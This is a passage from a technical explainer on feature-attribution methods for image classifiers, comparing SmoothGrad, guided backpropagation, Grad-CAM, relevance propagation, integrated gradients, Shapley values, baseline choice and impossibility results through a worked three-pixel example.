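Each ε_i is a fresh set of random values from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. "SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise" recommends setting σ to 10–20% of the range between the darkest and brightest values, and reports little change beyond about 50 copies. The maps look much cleaner, but the paper evaluated them only by eye.

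With enough copies, the average of the derivatives equals the derivative of the average logit. SmoothGrad therefore measures the sensitivity of a blurred version of the classifier, in which each image's logit is replaced by the mean logit of its noisy copies. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) points out that the blurring has no effect for a linear classifier, because the derivative is the same for every image.

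The noise counters saturation only in copies where it dims *a* and *b* enough for them to matter again. In the three-pixel classifier, the derivative with respect to *a* is 6 in copies where *a* + *b* falls below 1, and 0 in all others. The SmoothGrad score for *a* is therefore 6 times the probability that *a* + *b* falls below 1 in a copy.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Score of *a*, and of *b* | Score of *c* |
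|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.001 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.44 | 2 |
| 2 | 2.17 | 2 |

At the recommended noise level, the ranking is as wrong as before. Pixel *a* ranks above *c* only when the standard deviation reaches about 1.6. At that point, more than three quarters of the noisy brightness values are outside the range from 0 to 1, so no real image could contain them.

Smaller amounts of noise cause a milder form of the same problem. If a pixel is white, half of its noisy values will be brighter than white. The network was not trained on such values, so its response to them is little evidence of how it handles photographs. *AdaptGrad* (2024) argues that these out-of-range values also add noise of their own to the map, and puts their share at up to 12.62% in its experiment.

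### Changing the rule at the rectifier

Deconvolution and guided backpropagation alter the backward pass and leave the photograph unchanged. Zeiler and Fergus designed deconvolution to show what activates a unit inside a network. Simonyan and colleagues showed that it differs from backpropagation only at the ReLUs (rectifiers). In *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues combined the two methods' ReLU rules and called the result guided backpropagation.

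A ReLU receives an input *u* in the forward pass and a signal *R* from the logit in the backward pass. Backpropagation passes *R* on only if *u* is positive. Deconvolution passes *R* on only if *R* is positive, regardless of *u*. Guided backpropagation passes *R* on only if both are positive, which blocks signals from units that lower the output.

The running example shows what this does to the scores. As written earlier, the three-pixel classifier has a single ReLU, max(0, 1 − *a* − *b*), which the logit multiplies by −6. Another network could compute the same logit with two ReLUs, because for any allowed brightness

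6 · min(1, a + b) = 6 · max(0, a + b) − 6 · max(0, a + b − 1)

The table gives the score of *a*, which is also the score of *b*.

| Rule | One ReLU, fully lit | One ReLU, *a* and *b* at 0.2 | Two ReLUs, fully lit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Deconvolution | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0 | 0 | 6 |

With one ReLU, *a* and *b* raise the logit by switching off a unit that lowers it. The signal at that unit is −6, so the altered rules block it, and both pixels score 0 even in the darker image, where their true derivative is 6. With two ReLUs, the altered rules block only the unit that caps the evidence, and the pixels score 6 in the fully lit image. The two networks give identical outputs for every image, so the difference between 0 and 6 can't come from how the pixels affect the output.

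Springenberg and colleagues wrote that neither deconvolution nor guided backpropagation computes a true gradient. They wanted to picture what the upper layers of a network without pooling had learned, and guided backpropagation gave sharp images where deconvolution failed. But it has a serious defect as an explanation of one class. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, found that guided backpropagation's maps for "cat" and "dog" were nearly identical in a photograph containing both animals.

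### Grad-CAM: derivatives at an inner layer

Selvaraju and colleagues stopped the backward pass early, usually at the last convolutional layer. They expected that layer to be the best compromise between complex patterns and precise location. Let A^k_ij be the value of feature map *k* at row *i* and column *j*, and let *Z* be the number of positions. Grad-CAM first gives each feature map, or channel, a weight, which is the average derivative of the logit over all positions in that map:

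α_k = (1/Z) Σ_ij ∂S/∂A^k_ij

It then adds up the feature maps using these channel weights and sets negative totals to 0:

L_ij = max(0, Σ_k α_k A^k_ij)

Selvaraju and colleagues included the last step so that the maps would show only evidence for the class. Without it, the maps sometimes highlighted other objects.

Suppose the last convolutional layer has two feature maps of 2 by 2 positions.

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
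|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map 1, values | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Map 1, derivatives | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Map 2, values | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Map 2, derivatives | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Weighted sum | 4 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The derivatives average 1 for the first map and −1 for the second, so the weighted sum is the first map minus the second. Grad-CAM then enlarges the result to the size of the photograph by bilinear interpolation, which gives each pixel a weighted average of the nearest grid values.

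The enlarged map looks more detailed than it is. In VGG networks, the last feature maps have 14 by 14 positions, so a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels gets only 196 separate values, one for each block of 16 by 16 pixels. Interpolation between these values produces the smooth blobs in the final picture. The blobs' positions are approximate because each value is computed through many layers of filters and depends on pixels well outside its own block.

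Unlike the plain derivative, Grad-CAM finds the feature maps that the logit is sensitive to on average, then shows where those maps are active. These may not be the places that affected the logit. In the example, the derivative of the logit with respect to map 1 is 0 at the top right, so map 1's value of 4 there has no effect. Map 2 contributes 2 × (−1) = −2 at the same position, so the top right counts against the class. Grad-CAM still highlights it half as strongly as the top left.

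In *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, Draelos and Carin (2020) traced this fault to the averaging. Their method, HiResCAM, multiplies each value by its own derivative before adding up the maps, which gives 16, −2, −2 and 0 here. They proved that these numbers add up to the logit, apart from a constant, if only one fully connected layer follows (a layer that computes weighted sums of all its inputs). In one of their photographs, Grad-CAM suggested that the network had recognised a potted plant from the plant alone, but HiResCAM showed that other parts of the scene had contributed.

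The two methods give the same scores, up to a constant factor, for networks that average each feature map before a single final layer, because the derivatives are then the same at every position within a map. Whether averaging the derivatives does any harm therefore depends on the network. The proof doesn't cover networks such as VGG, which end in several fully connected layers.

Neither method solves saturation. If we treat the three lit pixels as a feature map and add a fourth lit pixel, *d*, that the classifier ignores, the derivatives are 0, 0, 2 and 0. Their mean is 0.5, so Grad-CAM gives all four pixels a score of 0.5. Pixels *a* and *b* get credit only because Grad-CAM spreads the derivative of *c* over every lit pixel, including *d*. HiResCAM gives scores of 0, 0, 2 and 0, the same as the plain derivative.

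Selvaraju and colleagues repeated the localisation test with a VGG network. The top-5 error was 46.41% for Grad-CAM and 51.46% for the plain derivative with colour segmentation. The match between Grad-CAM's error and Simonyan and colleagues' 46.4% is a coincidence, since the networks and test images were different. For 10.89% of the images, the network's five guesses did not include the correct class, so no map could have succeeded. A broad blob has an advantage over scattered dots in this test because it covers an object more evenly, not because it is more faithful.

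There are two ways to recover detail, and both have drawbacks. Applying Grad-CAM to an earlier layer gives a finer grid, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that the resulting maps distinguish less well between classes. They preferred to multiply the enlarged Grad-CAM map by the guided backpropagation map. The result, Guided Grad-CAM, shows the stripes on a cat and leaves out the dog beside it. But all of the fine detail comes from guided backpropagation, and Draelos and Carin cite work by Nie and colleagues showing that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the photograph. The map may therefore show stripes that are in the photograph but that the network did not use.

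### Vision transformers

A vision transformer turns each patch of the photograph, often 16 by 16 pixels, into a list of numbers called a token. In its attention layers, every token receives a weighted mix of all the tokens, with weights that the network computes for each photograph. A vision transformer has no convolutional feature maps, so people have to adapt Grad-CAM to use it. Maps of the derivative with respect to each pixel often show the patch grid.

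*LeGrad* (Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues, 2024; published at ICCV 2025) takes derivatives with respect to the mixing proportions. At each layer, it averages the tokens and applies the final classifier to that average to get a class score. It differentiates this score with respect to every mixing proportion in the layer, sets negative derivatives to 0, and averages the results to get one number per patch. The final map is the average of these numbers over all layers. A patch scores highly if increasing its mixing proportions would raise the class score.

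LeGrad was tested on 4,276 photographs with outlined objects, using a transformer with 16 by 16 patches. Each map was cut at half its maximum and compared with the true outline. The overlap (the area in both, divided by the area in either) averaged 58.66%, compared with 44.50% for an adapted Grad-CAM. This test again measures how well a map locates objects, so it has the weaknesses described above. LeGrad also computes class scores from the network's intermediate layers, which the classifier itself never does, so part of each map explains outputs that the classifier does not produce.

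Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DAVE*, go back to the pixels and ask which part of the derivative is worth keeping. They write each layer as a linear operation that depends on the input, plus a constant. For a single number, this means writing the layer as f(x) = g(x) · x, and the product rule then gives

f′(x) = g(x) + g′(x) · x

The first term is the multiplier that the layer applied to this input. The second describes how the multiplier would change if the input changed, and Wróbel and colleagues drop it because they blame it for much of the instability. If g(x) = x and the input is 3, the output is 9 and the derivative is 3 + 3 = 6. DAVE keeps only the first 3 and multiplies it by the input, which gives 9, the whole output. DAVE is therefore an attempt to measure contribution rather than sensitivity.

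DAVE then makes 50 copies of the photograph, each with a little noise and a rotation of up to 20 degrees. It computes a map of the multipliers for each copy, rotates the maps back, and averages them. The patch grid stays still while the photograph rotates, so the grid falls in a different place in each map after it is rotated back, and its pattern largely averages out. Finally, DAVE multiplies the average by the pixel values.

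On a transformer called DeiT-III, DAVE's highest score fell on the object 65.76% of the time, compared with 53.84% for the best competing method, 34.62% for LeGrad and 31.48% for SmoothGrad. Other results were closer. On ViT-B, an older transformer, DAVE put 78.60% of its total score inside the box around the object, compared with 80.82% for the best competitor. LeGrad produced the best outlines in its own paper but had a poor hit rate in this one, which suggests that the choice of localisation measure matters a good deal.

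Wróbel and colleagues acknowledge that the grid patterns they remove contribute to the network's behaviour, but regard them as uninformative because they hardly vary from one photograph to another. Removing them is reasonable if you want to know what is special about this photograph, but the map then deliberately omits part of how the classifier works. Multiplying by the pixel values also has a drawback, because any value that enters the network as 0 gets a score of 0, however much the classifier relies on it.

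In the three-pixel classifier, dropping the second term changes nothing, because a ReLU multiplies its input by 0 or 1 and that multiplier stays the same when the input changes slightly. Without the averaging, DAVE would score the fully lit pixels at 0, 0 and 2. These scores add up to 2, although the logit rises by 8 from the black image to the fully lit one.

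## Scores that divide the output among the pixels

In the fully lit three-pixel image, the derivative gives scores of 0, 0 and 2, although the logit is 8 units higher than for the black image. The methods in this section start from the total and divide it among the pixels. Let F be the output to explain, x the image, x′ the baseline and E_i the score of pixel *i*. The scores must satisfy

Σ_i E_i = F(x) − F(x′)

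The usual name for this requirement is completeness. It gives the scores a unit, so a score of 3 means the pixel accounts for 3 units of the logit. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) makes the similar point that completeness gives meaning to a score's size and sign.

Completeness alone rules out very little. Giving every pixel a score of 8/3 satisfies it, and so does giving all 8 units to *c*. Every method therefore needs a further rule for dividing the total.

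### Layer-wise relevance propagation

The first of the three main methods, from *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015), divides the output F(x) itself and needs no baseline image. It assumes that a positive output means the object is present and a negative one means it is absent, so 0 is the point of greatest uncertainty. If the network ends in a softmax, users normally remove it and start from the logit, as in *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning*.

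A backward pass then distributes the output layer by layer, and the amount that reaches a unit is its relevance. The total relevance must be the same at every layer. Bach and colleagues point out that this condition has many solutions, some of them useless. For example, one could divide the output of a linear classifier in proportion to the size of each input's term, ignoring its sign. The shares would add up correctly, but they would all have the same sign as the output, so no input could count against the prediction.

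Their basic rule keeps the signs. Suppose unit *j* receives z_ij = a_i · w_ij from each unit *i* below it, where a_i is the output of unit *i* and w_ij is the weight between them. Let z_j be the sum of these terms plus the unit's bias, which is a constant it adds. If unit *j* has relevance R_j, it passes to unit *i* the amount

R_i←j = (z_ij / z_j) · R_j

The relevance of unit *i* is the sum of everything it receives from the units above.

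We can work this through for the two-ReLU version of the three-pixel classifier. Its logit is 6h₁ − 6h₂ + 2c − 4, where h₁ = max(0, a + b) and h₂ = max(0, a + b − 1). In the fully lit image h₁ is 2 and h₂ is 1, so the logit is 12 − 6 + 2 − 4 = 4. The relevance at the output is also 4, so each term's relevance equals its value: 12 for h₁, −6 for h₂, 2 for *c* and −4 for the bias. The inputs to h₁ are equal, so *a* and *b* get 6 each from it. The sum inside h₂ is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so *a* and *b* each get (1/1) × (−6) = −6 from it, and the bias inside h₂ gets 6. The final scores are 0 for *a*, 0 for *b* and 2 for *c*, and the remaining 2 stays in the biases.

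These scores are the same as the derivative's. If ReLUs are a network's only nonlinear units, the fractions cancel from layer to layer, and the basic rule always gives each pixel a score equal to its value times its derivative. The basic rule therefore doesn't solve the problem of saturation.

The basic rule is also unstable when z_j is close to 0. If a unit's inputs are 1 and −0.99, the sum is 0.01, and the rule passes down 100 and −99 times the unit's relevance. Bach and colleagues offer two remedies. The ε-rule adds a constant ε to the size of the denominator, which keeps the shares bounded but absorbs some of the relevance. The αβ-rule treats positive and negative terms separately:

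R_i←j = R_j · (α · z⁺_ij / z⁺_j + β · z⁻_ij / z⁻_j), with α + β = 1

The plus and minus signs mark the positive and negative parts. With α = 1 and β = 0, only positive terms count. The positive terms at the output of the two-ReLU network are 12 from h₁ and 2 from *c*, so h₁ gets 12/14 of the 4 units, or 3.43, and *c* gets 0.57. h₁'s share then splits evenly between *a* and *b*. The table compares this with the single-ReLU version, whose logit is 2 − 6 · max(0, 1 − a − b) + 2c.

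| Rule | Scores of *a*, *b*, *c* with two ReLUs | Scores with one ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Basic rule | 0, 0, 2 | 0, 0, 2 |
| αβ-rule with α = 1, β = 0 | 1.71, 1.71, 0.57 | 0, 0, 2 |

The αβ-rule gives *a* and *b* a sensible share in one network and nothing in the other, although the two networks compute the same logit for every image. Guided backpropagation had the same fault. Users also mix the rules. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, for instance, uses the ε-rule with ε = 1 for the last layer and the αβ-rule for the convolutional layers. A relevance map is therefore hard to interpret without a list of the rules that produced it.

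The method has no explicit baseline, but 0 acts as one, because a pixel with value 0 contributes nothing to the next layer and so receives no relevance. This matters for blank areas, which can also be evidence. For example, the blank space at the top of a handwritten 1 helps distinguish it from a 7, which has a horizontal bar there. In one experiment, Bach and colleagues shifted the pixel values to average 0, which gave blank pixels a nonzero value and allowed them to receive relevance.

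### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan wanted scores that add up but do not depend on how the network is built. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, they move from the baseline to the image in a straight line and accumulate the derivatives along the way:

E_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Here α is the fraction of the way from the baseline to the image. By the chain rule, F changes along the line at a rate of Σ_i (x_i − x′_i) · ∂F/∂x_i. The integral of this rate from α = 0 to α = 1 is the total change, F(x) − F(x′). Each pixel's score is the integral of its own term, so the scores add up to the total change.

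With a black baseline, the three pixels in the running example all have brightness α. Until α reaches 0.5, *a* + *b* is below 1 and the derivative with respect to each of them is 6. After that it is 0, so *a* and *b* each score 3. The derivative with respect to *c* is always 2, so *c* scores 2, and the three scores add up to 8. Saturation isn't a problem here because the line passes through darker images in which *a* and *b* still affect the output.

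A program replaces the integral with an average over evenly spaced points. Five points, at α = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, give scores of 2.4, 2.4 and 2, which add up to only 6.8. With 25 points, the scores add up to 7.76. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value, and they recommend checking the total each time. This check misses errors that cancel between pixels.

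Any other path from the baseline to the image also gives scores that add up to the same total, so choosing the straight line needs some justification. If we turn on *a* first, then *b*, then *c*, the scores are 6, 0 and 2. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) chooses a different path for each photograph, changing the least important pixels first, and shows examples with less noise outside the object.

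### Shapley values

The third method comes from game theory. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide a group's earnings among its members. Applied to an image, the method starts from the baseline, switches the pixels to their true values one at a time, and measures how much each switch changes the output. It repeats this for every possible order of the pixels. A pixel's Shapley value is the average change it makes across all the orders.

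| Order | *a* | *b* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a*, *b*, *c* | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| *a*, *c*, *b* | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| *b*, *a*, *c* | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| *b*, *c*, *a* | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| *c*, *a*, *b* | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| *c*, *b*, *a* | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| Average | 3 | 3 | 2 |

In general, let N be the set of all *n* pixels, and let v(T) be the output when the pixels in the set T have their true values and the rest have baseline values. Then

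E_i = Σ_T [ |T|! (n − |T| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(T with i) − v(T) ]

The sum runs over all sets T that do not contain *i*. The fraction in front is the share of orders in which exactly the pixels in T come before *i*.

For the logit, Shapley values and integrated gradients agree. For the class probability they do not.

| Method, with black baseline | *a* | *b* | *c* | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.401 | 0.401 | 0.163 | 0.964 |
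| Shapley values | 0.431 | 0.431 | 0.101 | 0.964 |

Switching *c* from black to white adds 0.101 to the probability regardless of the order in which the pixels are switched, so that is its Shapley value. Integrated gradients also use images in which all three pixels are dim and the classifier is undecided. The probability rises steeply there, so *c* gets a higher score.

The two methods can disagree much more than this. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients give x₁ the whole output of 1, because x₁ is the smaller value along the straight line from the baseline to the input. The Shapley values are 0.5 each, because neither input changes the output while the other is at 0. Sundararajan and colleagues, who give this example, say that preferring either result is somewhat subjective.

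Exact Shapley values take too much computation for photographs. The pixels of a 100-by-100 image can be ordered in 10,000! ways, a number with more than 35,000 digits, and even one order takes 10,000 runs of the network. Programs therefore sample orders at random. In the running example, *a* adds either 6 or 0 with equal probability, so its average over 100 random orders has a standard error of 0.3. The changes within each order add up to 8, so sampling affects the split but not the total.

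Another approach, KernelSHAP, runs the network on a sample of sets T and fits a weighted linear model to the outputs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists it among the methods that compute the same quantity as exact Shapley values. For three pixels, the six partly lit images get equal weight. If we require the linear model to match the black and fully lit images exactly, the best fit has coefficients 3, 3 and 2. For photographs, software usually hides blocks of pixels together, which reduces computation but doesn't give each pixel its own score.

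### What the axioms settle

Sundararajan and colleagues used axioms because they distrusted experimental tests of the scores. If deleting the highest-scoring pixels barely changes the output, the scores could be wrong, or the network could be responding oddly to an unnatural image. The table lists the main axioms and whether three kinds of score satisfy them. The Shapley values in the table use a single fixed baseline.

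| Axiom | Statement | Derivative | Integrated gradients | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Σ_i E_i = F(x) − F(x′) | no | yes | yes |
| Sensitivity | If x and x′ differ only at pixel *i* and F(x) ≠ F(x′), then E_i ≠ 0 | no | yes | yes |
| Dummy | If F does not depend on x_i, then E_i = 0 | yes | yes | yes |
| Implementation invariance | If F(z) = G(z) for every image z, then F and G give the same scores | yes | yes | yes |
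| Linearity | E(sF + tG) = s · E(F) + t · E(G) for any numbers s and t | yes | yes | yes |
| Symmetry | If swapping x_i and x_j never changes F, and x_i = x_j and x′_i = x′_j, then E_i = E_j | yes | yes | yes |

The sensitivity axiom's name is confusing, because the derivative measures sensitivity in the sense used so far but fails the axiom. The derivative can be 0 for the only pixel that differs from the baseline. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) explains another axiom, affine scale invariance. Shifting or stretching the pixel values, and adjusting the baseline and model to match, should not change the scores. Integrated gradients satisfy this axiom, but the basic relevance rule does not, because it treats the number 0 as special.

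Which properties relevance propagation satisfies depends on the rule. The basic rule fails completeness when biases absorb part of the total, and the αβ-rule fails implementation invariance. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* shows that implementation invariance also fails for DeepLIFT, a related method that compares each unit's activity on the image with its activity on a baseline. For inputs that are never negative, max(0, x₁ − 1 − x₂) and max(0, max(0, x₁ − 1) − x₂) are the same function. At the input (3, 1) with baseline (0, 0), DeepLIFT gives scores of 1.5 and −0.5 for the first version but 2 and −1 for the second. Integrated gradients give 1.5 and −0.5 for both.

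Integrated gradients and Shapley values both satisfy every axiom in the table, so the axioms give no reason to prefer either. Theorems that single out one method first limit which methods are considered. Path methods integrate derivatives along some path from baseline to image. They satisfy completeness, dummy, linearity and implementation invariance, and so does an average of several path methods. Shapley values are such an average, over the *n*! paths that switch on one pixel at a time. Sundararajan and colleagues cite Friedman (2004) for the claim that only path methods satisfy these four axioms, which is too strong because it leaves out the averages.

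Sundararajan and colleagues prove that, among methods with a single path, only the straight line always satisfies symmetry. On any other path, one pixel is at some point further along than another. They construct a function that treats the two pixels alike but changes only during that stretch, so the two get different scores. The proof is sound, but it doesn't justify requiring a single path, and they acknowledge that averaging over paths is also possible.

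Shapley values have their own uniqueness theorem, by Lundberg and Lee (2017), which *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (2025) restates. They are the only scores that add up to the output, are 0 for missing features, and never fall when a change to the model leaves a feature's contribution the same or raises it. However, the theorem treats each pixel as either present or absent, so it excludes scores that depend on the classifier's response to half-dimmed pixels, as integrated gradients do.

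So the axioms exclude some poor methods but allow both of these. The choice between them may not matter much in practice, since *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) argues that the existing axioms tend to produce similar scores. The choice of baseline can have a much larger effect on the scores.

### Choosing a baseline

The table shows how the scores for the logit change with the baseline in the running example. Integrated gradients and Shapley values give the same scores in every row.

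| Baseline | *a* | *b* | *c* | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 3 | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| Dark grey (0.25) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Mid-grey (0.5) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| White | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average over random images | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |

For the last row, each pixel's brightness is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. All five rows satisfy completeness, but they differ on whether *a* matters more than *c*. With a mid-grey baseline, *a* and *b* already provide all the evidence they can, so making them white adds nothing. A white baseline is identical to the image, so there is no difference in output to divide.

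The same thing happens in photographs. In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020) applied integrated gradients to a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. With a black baseline, the map for a killer whale did not highlight the black parts of the whale. Any single-colour baseline has this problem, because the factor x_i − x′_i is 0 wherever the image matches the baseline. They compared this to a medical model that uses blood sugar as an input. If the baseline is 0, a patient whose blood sugar is 0 gets a score of 0 for it, even though that level would be fatal.

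Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a class probability near 0, so that the scores can be read as dividing the output. They add that the baseline should contain no signal, and they consider black suitable for that reason. Someone could imperceptibly alter a photograph of a microscope so that the classifier's score for "elephant" is 0, but the altered photograph would be a bad baseline because the pixel scores would partly reflect the alteration.

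Sturmfels and colleagues examine several alternatives:

- The maximum-distance baseline moves every colour value to whichever end of its range is further away. No pixel matches it, but it contains a lot of information about the photograph, so it hardly represents absence.
- A blurred copy removes detail in a way people find natural. Pixels that look like their neighbours barely change, so they tend to score low, and the map favours edges and fine texture.
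- Random noise has no fixed colour to be blind to. But some pixels will match it by chance, so it is better to average the scores over many noise images.
- Photographs from the training data can also serve as baselines, with the scores averaged over a large sample of them.

The last option is called expected gradients, and its formula averages over both the baseline and the position along the line:

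E_i = average over x′ and α of (x_i − x′_i) · ∂F/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′))

The scores now add up to F(x) minus the average output on the training photographs. They need more samples to converge than scores computed from a single baseline. *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) also criticises the method for often giving too much importance to irrelevant background.

When Sturmfels and colleagues replaced the highest-scoring pixels in 1,000 photographs, the logit usually fell fastest if the scores had been computed with training photographs or uniform noise as the baseline. A blurred baseline did equally well when the replacement was also a blur, which suggests that the result depends partly on how well the baseline matches the replacement. They declined to name a best baseline, and choosing one to suit the question seems more useful. A black image may be enough to learn why the classifier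 detects a whale rather than an empty frame, while training photographs are the natural comparison for learning what sets this photograph apart from typical ones.

### Realistic and unrealistic fills

Shapley values raise a related problem, because they need the classifier's output when some pixels are missing and the others are present. Sarpong and Commey distinguish three definitions of v(T). One takes the missing pixels from a single baseline. The marginal version takes them from randomly chosen reference images, without regard to the pixels that remain, and averages the outputs. The conditional version averages only over fills that are plausible given the remaining pixels:

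v(T) = E[F(X) | X_T = x_T]

The marginal and conditional versions always agree only if the pixels are statistically independent, which neighbouring pixels in a photograph never are.

Suppose we add a fourth pixel, *d*, which the classifier ignores but which always has the same brightness as *c* in the training images. Both are black in half of those images and white in the other half. With marginal fills, *c* scores 1 and *d* scores 0. With conditional fills, if we know that *d* is white, we know that *c* is white too, so each scores 0.5. The conditional version therefore violates the dummy axiom by giving credit to a pixel that the classifier ignores.

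Marginal fills have the opposite weakness, since they test the classifier on images that could never occur. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (2025) gives an example of how this can make scores misleading. SHAP is Lundberg and Lee's name for scores based on Shapley values. In the example, all the data lie on a ring, where the function depends on both of its inputs. The researchers chose the function's values away from the ring so that the first input's marginal Shapley value was 0 at every point on the ring. Someone who looked only at scores for real data would wrongly conclude that the function ignored that input.

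Marginal fills are still better for explaining what the classifier computes, because they never credit an unused pixel. Conditional fills are closer to the other aim Haufe and colleagues describe, which is to show which inputs are associated with the class.

### An impossibility theorem

Even with a good baseline, complete scores may not be enough to answer a user's question. The user may want to know about small changes to the image, such as whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the output, or whether changing the pixel has any effect at all. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for a rich enough family of classifiers, using complete and linear scores to answer such questions can be no better than guessing.

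"Linear" in the theorem means something different from the linearity axiom in the table. It applies to classifiers that are a sum of functions of single pixels, and requires each pixel to get the score it would have if its own function were the whole classifier. Integrated gradients and Shapley values both satisfy it. The theorem also assumes that the baseline lies at least partly outside the small range of brightness in question, as a black image normally does. Finally, the family of classifiers must include ones that behave in any specified way within that range and are made of straight pieces outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size can meet this last requirement.

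An example with one pixel shows why the theorem holds. The pixel has brightness 0.5 and baseline 0, and we want to know whether the output rises or falls as its brightness increases from 0.4 to 0.6. The two classifiers below are linear between the listed points.

| Brightness | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output of the first classifier | −3 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Output of the second classifier | −3 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

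Brightening the pixel raises the first output and lowers the second, but completeness forces the score to be 0 − (−3) = 3 in both cases, so we can't use the score to tell the classifiers apart. We could also give either classifier any score we like by changing its output at 0 while leaving it unchanged near 0.5. With many pixels, we can use classifiers that depend on only one of them, and linearity reduces the problem to the one-pixel case.

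The theorem expresses this as a limit on any test based on the scores. The test's chance of correctly recognising a rising classifier and its chance of correctly recognising a falling one, each for the worst case in the family, add up to at most 1, which a coin flip also achieves. A test based on the derivative, in contrast, is always correct if the derivative exists and the range is small enough. In the running example, the derivative shows that a slight dimming matters only for *c*, which the black-baseline scores of 3, 3 and 2 do not reveal.

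The worst cases in a theorem might not arise in ordinary networks, so Bilodeau and colleagues also studied averages. For functions of the form axⁿ − x, with *a* drawn from a normal distribution, they proved that under a mild condition on the baseline the score has the wrong sign between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of three sets of small images: handwritten digits, clothing and everyday objects. For 20 test images per network, they varied single pixels by up to 10% of their range and compared the true effects with the scores. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to random guessing, both on whether to brighten or darken a pixel and on whether the pixel had an unusually large effect.

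On these images, though, the derivative, SmoothGrad and LIME (which fits a linear model around the input) also performed close to chance. They did better only on some of the study's tabular datasets, so the experiment does not show that local scores are the better choice for photographs. The test was also hard for SHAP, which had to hide pixels in groups and could not isolate the single pixels it was tested on, and few users want to know the effect of changing one pixel by 10%.

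The theorem does not apply to linear classifiers, for which all of these methods give the right answer. Complete scores also still do what they were defined to do, which is to divide a difference from the baseline among the pixels. And one can still answer the local questions by running the classifier on many altered images. For ten pixels, such as a watermark on an X-ray, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a change of more than 1% in the output with over 90% reliability and no false alarms. This assumes a limit on how steeply the output can vary, and the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels.

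### Later theory

The theorem shows that scores satisfying completeness and linearity can fail to reveal how the classifier behaves near the image. It doesn't show that the two properties conflict, since integrated gradients satisfy both. Later summaries sometimes overstate the result, as Sarpong and Commey do when they describe it as proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. They also make the modest and sensible proposal that researchers report the baseline, path, fill and propagation rule along with the map.

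Similar negative results exist for scores that are not complete. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, call an explanation informative if learning it reduces the complexity of the set of functions that the model might be. By this standard, a derivative is uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, and SHAP is uninformative if the model could be any decision tree. They also derive conditions under which explanations become informative. The result for derivatives fits with Bilodeau and colleagues' finding that the derivative succeeds only for very small changes, since the derivative at one image does little to restrict what an arbitrary smooth function does a short distance away.

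*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of strongly correlated inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The result concerns a set of equally good models. If one model relies on input *a* and another on a correlated input *b*, a faithful ranking has to differ between them. This is a serious problem for anyone using a ranking to learn about the world, but it does not apply to explaining a single trained classifier with fixed weights.

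A method can also avoid the assumptions of Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem by giving up completeness or linearity. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), a method for language models, gives up both. It learns scores that determine which parts of the model to keep. Only comparisons between the scores matter, so adding the same number to all of them changes nothing and their total has no meaning. Such scores do not measure how much of the output each part accounts for, and a method outside the theorem may still answer local questions badly.

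## Scores based on hiding or keeping parts of the image

These methods hide part of the image, or keep only part of it, and score the pixels by how the class probability changes. Unlike Shapley values, which also depend on hiding pixels, the scores don't have to add up to a fixed total. Several of these methods need only the classifier's outputs, so they also work when its weights are secret.

### Sliding a grey square

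In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) tested whether their network recognised objects or only the surroundings. They moved a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position, a method called occlusion. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the most probable label became "tennis ball" if the ball was still visible. In a photograph of a car, the most active feature map of the last convolutional layer responded to the lettering, but the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel, so strong activity inside the network is a poor guide to what the output depends on.

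A pixel's occlusion score is how much the class probability falls when the square covers that pixel. In the running example, with black as the fill, the scores are 0, 0 and 0.101, which is the same ranking the derivative gives. Hiding one pixel at a time misses any evidence that is also present in another pixel.

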